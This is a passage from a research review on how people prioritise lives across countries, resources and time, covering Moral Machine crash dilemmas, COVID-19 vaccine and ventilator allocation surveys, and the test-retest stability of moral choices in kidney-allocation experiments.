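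Individualism is also correlated with wealth, education and the quality of public institutions, any of which might affect how people answer. Awad and colleagues say they do not try to identify the ultimate cause. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so 87 countries provide less evidence than 87 independent cases would.

The clusters only partly match cultural groupings. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine smaller clusters and compared them with a standard cultural map of the world. About 59 per cent of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, much more than expected by chance. Among the exceptions, Vietnam and Tunisia were in the same cluster as Britain and the United States.

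### Who answered, and what a country's score hides

The visitors chose to take part and were not typical of their countries. About 70 per cent were men, and most had gone to college. As Inside Science noted, they also had to be able to afford internet access. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American respondents to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. The strongest preferences, including the one for the young, hardly changed.

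That is reassuring about the United States, but the reweighting was not repeated for the other 129 countries. Reweighting also assumes that a 60-year-old woman who visits the website thinks like one who doesn't, which is a riskier assumption where few people are online. A student in Nairobi who plays a game about self-driving cars may have more in common with a student in Berlin than with most Kenyans, in which case the data would understate the differences between countries. If the website attracted different kinds of people in different places, the data could instead exaggerate those differences.

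A country's score also hides disagreement among its residents. If people in a country save the younger group 75 per cent of the time, everyone there may lean moderately towards the young, or three quarters may always save the young while the rest always save the old. A machine that applied the national average would act the same way in both cases. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) simplifies further by representing each of 137 countries as a single voter, with 24 weights fitted to the answers of everyone in that country who used the website.

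This paper and the one by Ng and Kasneci, who use the country scores to test language models, both rely on the original Moral Machine data. They show that researchers still treat the differences between countries as a benchmark, but they can't show whether a new sample of people would produce the same ones.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how an autonomous car should share out risk between road users as it adjusts its position in its lane. Participants weighed the probability and severity of accidents in very similar ways across all the countries. Because they were distributing risk and nobody was certain to die, the study does not replicate the Moral Machine, which asked people to choose a victim.

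### Agreement about vaccines

Two surveys from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic asked people in several countries who should be vaccinated first. The larger one is reported in *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* (Duch, Roope et al., 2021). The researchers recruited 15,536 adults between November 2020 and January 2021 in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, France, India, Italy, Spain, Uganda, Britain and the United States. In most of these countries they used quotas to make the samples resemble the national population, but the Indian and Ugandan samples were mainly urban.

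Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary people and chose which person in each pair should get the vaccine immediately. The 248,576 profiles varied at random in age, occupation, income, risk of catching and passing on the virus, and risk of dying from it. Because the profiles list the risk of death separately from age, researchers can estimate how much age itself affects the choices.

Across all the countries combined, respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose someone over 65 than someone under 26. A high risk of death or of transmission had a larger effect, adding about 15 points, and a key occupation such as nursing or policing added about 20. Part of the age effect may reflect respondents' doubt that a 79-year-old and a 25-year-old could face the same risk, and the rest suggests that they gave priority to old age itself.

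Respondents in almost every country preferred older candidates to 25-year-olds. The exception was China, where respondents preferred the 25- and 40-year-olds to the two oldest groups. Duch and colleagues suggest two explanations: the Chinese sample contained many young people, and Chinese respondents may have been wary of giving a newly developed vaccine to the elderly. The first explanation looks weaker because young and old respondents had broadly similar priorities in the pooled data.

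Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, surveyed 4,366 people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States just before vaccination began. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary people who varied in age, sex, occupation, citizenship, medical conditions, whether they had children and whether they had registered early. In most of the countries, candidates aged 61 and 76 were about 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen than candidates aged 27. Germany was the exception, with respondents favouring the 42- and 61-year-olds over both the youngest and the oldest candidates.

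In a second task, respondents ranked eight groups by how soon they should get the vaccine. Health-care workers came first, and in every country except Germany the top three also included people with medical conditions and the elderly. Children usually came fourth or fifth.

When describing their own priorities, about 40 per cent of people wrote that old age was the most important characteristic, but it made only a modest difference to their choices between pairs of profiles. Munzert and colleagues suggest that people are not always aware of the rules of thumb they use. Another possible reason is that "old age" in a written answer includes the medical risks that come with it, whereas the paired profiles partly separate age from those risks.

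Not every survey found that respondents favoured the old. Munzert and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which age made no difference, and Duch and colleagues cite a Belgian one that found no preference for people over 60. Differences in survey design may explain these results better than culture does, since the Netherlands and Belgium are culturally close to several countries where respondents did favour the old.

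### Why culture seems to matter more in the crash

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers present their results. Z-scores show how countries differ from one another, however small the differences are, whereas the vaccine studies compare the effects themselves. If we look only at which age group each country favoured, countries disagreed more about the vaccine. Every ranked country favoured the young in the crash, but China favoured a different age group from the other countries for the vaccine.

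The sizes of the differences are also hard to compare. The Moral Machine always set younger characters against older ones, while the vaccine surveys drew both ages at random, so some pairs were the same age. Awad and colleagues expect that including dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve their age effect. Their range across countries would then shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.3, a gap of about 0.1. In the vaccine surveys, China differs from the pooled result by more than 0.1, because the pooled effect favours the old by about 0.1 and China's favours the young.

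The vaccine surveys might also have found less agreement if they had covered more East Asian and Muslim countries. The five-country study included none of those that make the Eastern cluster distinctive, and the 13-country study left out Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

China is the most informative case because it appears in both the Moral Machine and the larger vaccine study. Chinese respondents were the least keen among the 13 countries to vaccinate the old first, though they should have been especially keen if their weak preference for the young in the crash dilemma came from a general respect for elders. Worries about the safety of a new vaccine could explain this without any change in values, as could official policy, since China vaccinated people aged 18 to 59 before the elderly. Either way, a country's ranking in the crash dilemma is a poor guide to its ranking on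 vaccine priority. This is a problem for Ng and Kasneci's method, which assumes that countries keep the same order when the decision changes from fatal crashes to whom a robot should help first. They acknowledge the risk of moving a benchmark from one setting to another.

There are also reasons to expect real agreement about vaccines. People everywhere faced the same disease and had heard similar facts about who was most likely to die. They could support protecting those people whether they cared most about saving lives, helping the vulnerable or respecting the old. In the crash, neither group is at greater risk of death, so people are left with conflicting considerations, such as years of life left and respect for elders.

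This explains why countries agree that old people should have high priority, but it does not fully explain why they agree about age when the profiles state the risk of death separately. Any extra weight a culture gave to age itself should still show up in that comparison.

Publicity may have made the answers more alike, because experts had already proposed priority groups when the surveys began. Munzert and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have repeated what they thought was the acceptable answer. But Duch and colleagues found that vaccination plans differed more between countries than public preferences did, so people did not simply copy their own governments.

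Similar samples could also make countries appear to agree. The same company, Respondi, supplied respondents for the five-country study and for most of the 13-country one, and people who join online survey panels may resemble one another across borders. But respondents in the 13-country study still differed sharply by country on other questions. About 60 per cent of the French sample opposed compulsory vaccination, for example, while most respondents in India, China and Uganda strongly supported it.

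A better test would give the same people in each country both the crash and the vaccine questions, with the same ages and stated risks. Researchers could then see whether a country that gives little weight to youth in one decision also does so in the other.

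## How priorities differ with what is being allocated

The Moral Machine and the vaccine surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents, and either difference could explain why their results diverge. In *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders (2021) avoided part of this problem by asking one sample about two resources, an intensive care bed and an early dose of vaccine. The 1,461 respondents came from a panel that represents the Dutch population and answered in October 2020, at the start of the country's second wave of COVID-19.

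For each resource, respondents read about two imaginary people and chose which should have priority. They could not choose a tie or a coin toss. The people's attributes varied at random. Each person was 27, 52 or 77 years old, had a healthy weight or was obese, and worked as a nurse, a teacher or an administrative assistant or had no job (before retirement, for 77-year-olds). Each had planned a holiday in Barcelona and had either cancelled it or gone despite official advice not to travel.

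The table shows how far each attribute raised or lowered a claimant's chance of getting priority, in percentage points.

| Attribute of the claimant | Intensive care | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 52 years old, compared with 27 | no clear difference | +5.4 |
| 77 years old, compared with 27 | −13.6 | no clear difference |
| Travelled against advice | −31.5 | −28.5 |
| Unemployed, compared with a nurse | −23.4 | −22.3 |
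| Administrative assistant, compared with a nurse | −11.5 | −10.1 |
| Obese | −7.4 | −5 |

Only the effect of age differed much between vaccines and intensive care. Respondents penalised the traveller, the unemployed person and the obese person by similar amounts for both resources, but they penalised older claimants only for intensive care. Careless answers to the vaccine question can't explain this, because they would have weakened all the effects.

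The estimates for age have standard errors of about 3 points. The advantage of 52-year-olds for the vaccine is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and the true effect of being 77 could be several points in either direction.

The average for 77-year-olds also combines opposing preferences from younger and older respondents. Among respondents aged 16 to 40, a 77-year-old was 20.7 points more likely than a 27-year-old to get the vaccine, but among those over 60, the 77-year-old was 7.5 points less likely. For intensive care, all age groups preferred the youngest patient to the oldest. So the order of priority reversed only among younger respondents, while older ones put the young first for both resources. Self-interest would predict the opposite pattern for the vaccine. Because each respondent made only one choice per resource, the study shows a reversal in group averages but not how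 many individuals changed their order.

Reeskens and colleagues suggest that people prefer the young because the young can give more back to society. That would be a reason to prefer a 27-year-old for both resources, so it can't by itself explain why preferences differed between them. A more obvious possible explanation is that the two questions included different information. In the intensive care question, doctors gave both patients the same chance of survival. The vaccine question included no information about risk, at a time when most people knew that COVID-19 was especially dangerous to the old.

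### One aim can produce both orders

Saving lives can mean giving a ventilator to the patient with the better outlook, but a vaccine to the person with the worse one. In *Race and resource allocation*, Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022) found both patterns among 2,580 adults in the United States and Britain, half of whom answered questions about ventilators and half about vaccines. When two patients had a 50 and a 40 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator, 72 per cent of respondents chose the one with the better chance. When two people had a 15 and a 10 per cent chance of severe COVID-19, 71 per cent gave the vaccine to the one at greater risk.

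The aim of saving lives could also explain many results from surveys about a single resource. In April 2020, Gollust, Saloner and colleagues asked 1,007 American adults how much priority eight groups should have for a future coronavirus vaccine (*US Adults' Preferences for Public Allocation of a Vaccine for Coronavirus Disease*, 2020). The share of respondents who chose "high" priority was 81.0 per cent for seriously ill children, 80.6 per cent for people aged 65 and over, and 75.2 per cent for seriously ill middle-aged people, but only 39.2 per cent for children at moderate risk and 29.0 per cent for adults at moderate risk. Danger seems to have mattered much more than age, although more respondents gave high priority to children than to adults when both were at moderate risk.

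The survey had no group of old people at low risk, so it can't show how respondents would have rated them. Respondents could also rate as many groups as they liked as high priority, and 17.7 per cent rated all eight that way. The 80.6 per cent therefore measures how many people think the old have a strong claim, not how many would put them ahead of someone else.

In *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, Huseynov, Palma and Nayga (2020) asked 586 Americans to divide 100 ventilators among ten age groups, from under 10 to over 90, when 1,000 patients with similarly severe symptoms each needed one. Giving more to one group therefore meant giving less to another. On average, respondents gave more than an equal share of 10 ventilators to groups under 40 and less to groups over 60. They tended to give their own age group about 10, and even respondents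 over 60 favoured patients under 20.

Respondents could reasonably assume that, even with similar symptoms, a 20-year-old was more likely than an 85-year-old to survive on a ventilator and would live much longer afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model prognosis. Their results fit a preference for youth, but also fit the aim of saving as many lives or years of life as possible.

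### What remains when the facts are equal

Separating these explanations requires information about each claimant's prospects. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, collected more than 75,000 choices from over 5,000 people in 11 countries. According to Ohio State University's *How people would choose who gets scarce COVID-19 treatment* (2020), each choice was between two patients who differed in ten characteristics, including age and probability of survival. These two accounted for about half of people's decisions. Since the descriptions gave age and chance of survival separately, the chance of survival can't be the only reason age mattered.

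Two other studies told respondents each patient's chance of survival as well as their age, but they disagree about how much age adds. In the Australian choice experiment *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, about two thirds of people favoured patients who were younger, more likely to survive, in better health before catching COVID-19, or caring for someone. The remaining third chose more or less at random. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Survival probability is deciding factor in American perceptions of COVID-19 triage* (2022) reports that in a survey of over 2,000 American households, the chance of survival decided most people's choices and age was only moderately important to some. Respondents under 30 favoured both young and old patients over those aged 40 to 60, which doesn't fit any simple rule about years of life.

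Younger patients normally have more years left to live, but the British ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues gave both patients the same life expectancy as well as the same chance of survival. Most of its 763 respondents still chose the younger patient unless the two were close in age. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65 per cent chose to toss a coin. When frailty affected neither survival nor life expectancy, 60 to 69 per cent chose the less frail patient in most comparisons, and the share rose when frailty worsened a patient's prospects.

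The table compares what the main studies told respondents and which age group they favoured.

| Study and resource | Survival or risk of death | Years left to live | Age group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huseynov and colleagues, ventilators | not given | not given | younger |
| Reeskens and colleagues, intensive care | equal | not given | younger |
| Jin and colleagues, ventilator | given separately | not given | younger |
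| Wilkinson and colleagues, ventilator | equal | equal | younger |
| Reeskens and colleagues, vaccine | not given | not given | middle-aged, slightly |
| 13-country study, vaccine | given separately | not given | older, except in China |

For life-saving treatment, then, the preference for the young doesn't depend entirely on expected benefit. The vaccine results are harder to explain. Suppose two people face the same risk of death, and a resource raises each one's chance of survival by p. For someone who cares about years of life, the younger person's lead is

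w · p · (L₁ − L₂)

where w is the weight on a year of life, and L₁ and L₂ are the years that the younger and the older person would live if saved. Say these are 50 and 10 years. A ventilator that raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points gives the younger person a lead of 16w, and a vaccine that raises it by 2 points gives a lead of 0.8w. The lead shrinks but never changes sign. The same is true of a weight on years already lived, which also favours the young whenever the resource helps both people equally.

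If these weights stayed the same and people accepted the stated risks, they should have favoured the young for vaccines too, only less strongly. But respondents in almost all of the 13 countries favoured the old. That leaves the two explanations already raised for that study: respondents gave old age itself a positive weight, or they doubted the stated risks.

Kappes and colleagues found signs of such doubt. When two people had the same stated risk of severe COVID-19, 59 per cent of respondents gave the vaccine to an obese person over someone of healthy weight, and 44 per cent gave it to a man over a woman. Sympathy is an unlikely reason, since respondents thought that obese people had more control over their health outcomes than men or members of racial minorities did. Respondents may have known that obesity and male sex make COVID-19 more dangerous, and added that danger to the stated risk.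 For ventilators, the same knowledge would be a reason to favour the other patient. At equal chances of survival, 41 per cent did choose the patient of healthy weight, but only 23 per cent chose the woman, and most of the others tossed a coin.

People may treat age in the same way. If so, part of the apparent weight on old age in vaccine surveys reflects a belief about risk. But such beliefs do not always affect people's choices. The Dutch respondents gave obese people lower priority even for the vaccine, perhaps because profiles that mentioned forbidden holidays and unemployment made them think about who was at fault.

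Race also affected choices about vaccines more than choices about ventilators. At equal risk, 44 per cent of respondents gave the vaccine to a Black or ethnic minority recipient and 7 per cent to a white one. For ventilators, the shares were 15 and 16 per cent. The researchers had reminded respondents that COVID-19 had killed members of racial minorities at higher rates, so the difference could reflect a concern for fairness between groups as well as doubts about the stated risk.

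### Drawing lots

Lotteries aren't popular, even though more than four fifths of respondents in that survey tossed a coin when they had no medical difference to go on. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. A random half of the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most.

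Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, but the doctors had more support in every country. Each person saw only one method, so the lottery's lower ratings can't be the result of people comparing it directly with the doctors.

These results fit with the popularity of the coin toss if people accept chance only when they have no better information. Nurses with different medical histories would gain different amounts from a vaccine, and a lottery ignores those differences. But that doesn't explain an earlier experiment, described by Thomas and colleagues, in which most Dutch students thought two patients equally deserving of a hospital bed, yet only 17 per cent used a coin toss to choose between them.

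Lotteries did even worse in a survey about ventilators. *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) asked representative samples in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States which methods hospitals should consider. On average, lotteries scored between 13 and 19 out of 100, depending on the country, while order of arrival scored between 50 and 66. The question differed from the one about nurses, and respondents rated several methods together, so the lower score doesn't prove that people mind lotteries more for ventilators than for vaccines.

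This survey also gives some idea of how many people would rather not compare patients. In each national sample, between 23 and 35 per cent of people rated none of the five criteria, which included prognosis and age, above both order of arrival and a lottery. In a study like the Dutch one, these people would still have to pick a patient, and the analysis would count their choices as preferences about age, weight or occupation.

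### Where COVID-19 was spreading fastest

People's preferences between the same two patients can depend on how serious the local outbreak is. Jin and colleagues found this effect, and Ohio State University reports that people in areas with more COVID-19 cases were more likely to favour the young. Since a hypothetical patient's prospects don't depend on where the respondent lives, this looks like a change in how respondents weigh the patients' ages. The researchers connect it with earlier findings that people who feel a loss of control make more utilitarian choices.

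Another of their results fits that explanation less well. People who felt more personally affected by the pandemic put less emphasis on the chance of survival, which a utilitarian should care about most. Another possible explanation is that places with many cases in April 2020, when the study took place, had different kinds of residents.

The ventilator survey by Awad and colleagues shows that such comparisons can mislead. Across 20 countries, rejection of triage was less common where more people had died of COVID-19 (a correlation of −0.67). Within the United States, however, the researchers found no such relationship across states or as the epidemic progressed. They suspect that some other difference between countries explains the correlation, rather than severe outbreaks persuading people to accept triage. The survey measured whether people accept triage at all, not how much age matters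 to them. It therefore does not refute the result about local cases, but it weakens the case for reading that result as causal.

### Road and pavement

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) changed the physical setting but kept the stakes much the same. They put 189 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour. Figures appeared out of the fog in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane.

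On an ordinary road, drivers tended to spare a child over an adult and an adult over an old man. To check that drivers weren't just sparing the smaller figure, the researchers included a kneeling adult as short as the child. Drivers still spared the child more often.

In other trials, one lane was a pavement. German law punishes driving on pavements, and pedestrians there have reason to expect safety, so the researchers expected drivers to protect them. The pavement had a surprisingly small effect. When one adult stood on the pavement and two to seven stood on the road, most drivers mounted the pavement to save the larger group, though they did so more consistently for three people than for two. When children were on the road and adults were on the pavement, most drivers spared the children.

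Faulhaber and colleagues found no sign of an interaction between age and place, and conclude that the pattern is compatible with independent effects. But the test was weak because no trial put children on the pavement and adults on the road. Most drivers also spared children anyway, which left little room for place to have an effect. The drivers were mostly men, and their average age was 24.

The stakes were also not entirely clear, since some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. These participants may have spared children partly because they thought a child would suffer worse injuries than an adult.

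### Medicine, loans and education

The field in which people use an AI system can change which moral principles they want it to follow. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for one randomly assigned purpose: medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank loan application, or education. Participants then made 11 choices between two AI systems, each displaying four of 11 ethical principles.

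Across the three fields as a whole, privacy influenced choices most, followed by fairness and transparency, but fairness came first for loans and avoiding harm came first for medicine. Each had a coefficient of about 0.3 in that field. In the statistical model, this means that people would choose a system displaying the principle about 57 per cent of the time over an otherwise identical system displaying solidarity, the least popular principle. In loans, the figure for avoiding harm would be only 51 or 52 per cent. In education, fairness, transparency and avoiding harm all had less influence than average.

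Participants were randomly assigned to a field, so differences between the three groups are unlikely to explain these results. But a wrong diagnosis can injure someone in a way that a rejected loan application usually can't, so even someone who gives physical safety the same weight in every field would care more about avoiding harm in medicine. Participants were also choosing a system for their own treatment, loan or education, so their answers partly reflect self-interest. A loan applicant can want fair treatment without having any view about what other applicants deserve.

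Participants also differed widely around these averages. Carroll and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their choices. The largest group, 47 per cent of participants, was nearly indifferent to every principle except responsibility. The smallest, 8 per cent, cared intensely about avoiding harm, with a coefficient of 2.08. Being assigned to medicine raised a participant's chance of belonging to this last group by about 7 percentage points. Multiplying 0.07 by 2.08 gives about 0.15, which matches the whole increase in the average coefficient for avoiding harm in medicine. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the medical setting made avoiding harm decisive for a few people and barely changed the priorities of the rest.

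## How priorities change over time

Nearly all the surveys described so far asked each person each question once. That is enough to show which option a group favours, but not what any one person thinks, because the same person might answer differently a week later. To measure how often answers change, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again.

### The same kidney patients, several times over

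Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, with about two days between sessions. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so the study may understate how much answers vary.

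The patients differed in eight attributes: child dependants, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The profiles did not give the patients' ages, so the study shows how steady people are about a hard moral choice, but not about age in particular.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and attributes each time so that participants would not recognise the pairs. The pairs ranged from the easiest, where almost every attribute favoured the same patient, to the hardest, where four attributes favoured each patient. In one of the hardest pairs, the first patient had waited longer, could work more hours and had no criminal record, but the second had four children instead of two and would gain 15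 years of life instead of 10.

For each repeated pair S and person i, response stability is

RS(S, i) = (times i chose their usual patient in S) / (times i saw S)

where the usual patient is the one the person chose at least half the time. The measure runs from 0.5 to 1. (The sentence that introduces the formula in the paper describes the opposite quantity, the share of answers that deviate from the usual one.) Response instability is 1 − RS. It averaged about 6 per cent for the steadiest pair and 20 per cent for the least steady, and it was higher when more attributes conflicted.

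Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier run two studies with fewer people but more sessions, up to ten in two weeks, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In the two studies, 19 and 52 participants answered enough questions to analyse. In the larger study, almost everyone agreed about three of the repeated pairs, and individuals gave their usual answer to these about 99 per cent of the time. For three controversial pairs, the figure was 86 to 88 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

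Answers to one controversial pair split almost evenly, 53 per cent to 47, yet individuals repeated their own choice 86 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people rather than within them. The amount of information to compare mattered little, since one of the pairs that people answered almost perfectly consistently differed in all five of the study's attributes, just as the controversial pairs did. People wavered when, by their own standards, the two patients had similarly strong claims.

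### What noise alone would produce

Suppose someone's priorities never change, but inattention and chance mean that they pick patient A with probability 0.9 each time. They depart from their usual answer 10 per cent of the time. Two askings disagree if they pick A and then B, or B and then A:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

So this person contradicts themselves in 18 per cent of repeats without changing their mind. The 6 to 20 per cent in the kidney study, by contrast, is how often people depart from their usual answer. If everyone did so at the same rate, between 11 and 32 per cent of repeats would conflict.

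At the other extreme, a person who tossed a coin every time would have an average instability of about 34 per cent over six askings (a stability of 0.66). This is below 50 per cent because the formula counts whichever patient comes up more often as the usual choice. Participants who attended three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, so for them an instability of 20 per cent is more than halfway to the level expected from pure chance.

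Noise also makes majorities look smaller. If 80 per cent of people favour the younger of two patients, but everyone mistakenly answers the opposite of what they believe 10 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of answers will favour the younger one. Repeating the question helps to identify an individual's preference. If errors are independent, someone with the same error rate will give their usual answer at least two times out of three in 97 per cent of cases.

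Random noise would make people change their answers more often when they find a pair difficult, although Keswani and colleagues found this pattern and argue from it that instability is more than noise. In the model of precedence used earlier, a person chooses A when S(A) − S(B) + e is greater than zero. If the noise e is equally likely to take any value between −5 and 5, the person chooses A 90 per cent of the time when A leads by 4 points, and 60 per cent of the time when A leads by 1 point. The same noise therefore reverses the closer decision four times as often.

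People whose choices seemed to draw on many attributes also changed their answers more, but noise could explain this too. The researchers inferred which attributes mattered to each person by fitting a statistical model to their choices. Someone who cares only about years of life gained but clicks carelessly will seem to care about several other attributes, because some will match the careless clicks by chance.

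Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers vary. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a message naming the patient who was about to get the kidney and let them go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, which suggests that few pressed the wrong button. For the controversial pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Hesitation between two patients with similarly strong claims would explain the longer times better than haste.

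Some of the hesitation may be indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who sees two patients as equal can choose a different one each time and still follow a consistent rule. Their questions required respondents to choose a patient and didn't offer a coin toss. If the British ventilator survey had also required a choice, many of the respondents who tossed a coin would probably have appeared to have unstable preferences.

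### Evidence that goes beyond noise

If people's priorities stay fixed within a sitting, asking them the same questions repeatedly can separate errors from changes of mind. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* describes a family of "true and error" models based on this assumption and on the assumption that errors are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the amount by which disagreement between sittings exceeds disagreement within them measures change in priorities.

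Let d be the share of repeats that conflict within a session, and q the probability that a person's true preference reverses between sessions. The share that conflict between sessions is then

d + q(1 − 2d)

With d = 0.18 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.244. A researcher who found conflicts in 18 per cent of repeats within sessions and 24.4 per cent between sessions could conclude that a tenth of preferences had reversed. The kidney study would allow this comparison, since each repeated pair appeared twice per session and Keswani and colleagues have released their data. Their own measure of response stability pools all responses to a repeated pair, within and between sessions.

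They also looked for change using a measure they call model stability. For each person, they fitted one statistical model to the 60 choices from each session and used each model to predict the answers to 10,000 new pairs. They then counted how often the models from two sessions agreed and corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 90 per cent of pairs and chance alone would give 50 per cent, model stability is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

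Errors in a person's answers can make the fitted models differ even if the person's priorities are constant, so low agreement between models does not by itself show that priorities changed. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, while models fitted to a simulated person who followed one rule without error agreed on 88 per cent. They took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but a real person with fixed priorities and an error rate of 10 per cent would also fall short of 88 per cent.

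In the larger kidney study, model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, so time explains little of the variation. But errors that are equally common in every session would not produce this trend, because models from sessions two days apart should then agree no better than models from sessions eight days apart.

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports a similar pattern over a much shorter time, in an experiment on choices between snacks. Participants who saw the same pair of snacks twice in one session were more likely to choose the same snack both times if the two trials were close together. Either their tastes drifted during the session or they remembered what they had just chosen. Either explanation weakens the assumption that answers within one sitting differ only through independent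 errors.

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well computer models could predict each person's choices. They split participants at the median of each measure, giving 147 people with steady answers and steady models, 153 who were unsteady in both respects, and about 100 who were unsteady in only one. Neural networks trained on each individual's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady in both respects than for those steady in both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, but that model made more errors than the individual models in every group.

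Noise would produce such a gap even if nobody changed their mind. The best possible prediction is wrong 10 per cent of the time for someone who picks A with probability 0.9, and 30 per cent of the time for someone who picks A with probability 0.7. Noise does not explain as easily why predictions for the least steady group got worse. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, and in three cases out of four its errors increased with the number of questions since training. Either shifting priorities or growing carelessness could cause this, but growing carelessness would also make people's two answers to the same pair within a session conflict more often in later sessions.

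Sorting people by how steady they appear creates a further difficulty. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* demonstrates it with a simulation in which participants with fixed tastes rate some items, choose between pairs they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen items seem to gain value relative to the rejected ones. Because ratings are noisy, two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. Participants tend to choose the one they liked more all along, and the second rating then reveals the difference. In the kidney study, the researchers used the same answers to form the groups and to describe how each group's priorities changed, so some of the difference between groups may have arisen in a similar way.

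### Reflection, fatigue and simplification

A change that goes beyond noise can have several causes. In the kidney study, participants whose answers were steady relied more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and saved effort by ignoring the less important attributes, or that they may have started without a settled view and worked out what they cared about by making many choices.

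Tiredness from one session should wear off before the next, since the sessions were two days apart, but boredom with the task might last longer. Participants may also have made fewer mistakes as they got used to the task. Unimportant attributes would then match their choices less often by chance, and their priorities would appear to narrow without having changed.

Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each attribute had influenced them. Those with steady answers rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected, which suggests that some of them were taking a shortcut rather than judging the other attributes irrelevant. But the difference between groups was only borderline statistically significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the attributes instead of rating them.

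Reflection is easier to test for, because a person who has changed their mind for a reason should normally stick to the new view. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) applied this idea to six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants, nearly all of them British, rated on a seven-point scale whether the person facing each dilemma should make the sacrifice, then did so again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent of the 288 participants crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", with a range of 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas. Almost half did not cross it in any dilemma.

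The 14 per cent is the rate at which answers changed between two askings, so it should be compared with the 18 per cent in the noise calculation, not the 10 per cent. Someone who departs from their usual answer about 8 per cent of the time would show roughly that rate of change. By this rough conversion, answers to the dilemmas were about as unstable as answers to the easier kidney choices.

The researchers asked a third time after another week. The odds of crossing the midpoint between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had crossed it between the first two. If those people had changed their minds for good, they should have given the same answer in the third round as in the second. Random variation in people's answers would produce this pattern. For example, a person who picks A with probability 0.9 each time has a 50 per cent chance of switching in the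 third round if their first two answers differed, but only an 11 per cent chance if they matched.

Other evidence also counted against reflection as the explanation for changed answers. About 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not change their answers more often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention mood, tiredness and surroundings as possible causes that they did not investigate.

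The table sets out how a researcher might tell the explanations apart. The entries are predictions that follow from each explanation, not results.

| Cause of the new answer | After a rest | At a third asking | When shown both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | no effect | usual answer returns | calls one a slip, or sees a tie |
| Fatigue | old priorities return | varies with tiredness | prefers the answer given when fresh |
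| Simplification | fewer attributes still count | new answer remains | says the other attributes matter less |
| Reflection | new priorities remain | new answer remains | gives a reason for the change |

Researchers can't distinguish the last two rows by looking only at people's choices, because both produce a lasting change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether a system should follow a person's earlier or later preference.

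None of these experiments asked about age, but they suggest that choices based on age will be less stable when the decision is close. Someone who would give a ventilator to a patient of 20 over one of 80 will probably say the same next week, but their choice between patients of 60 and 65 may change from one day to the next.

### Spring and autumn

The kidney studies followed the same people for about two weeks. Research on seasons covers more than a decade, but with different people each week.

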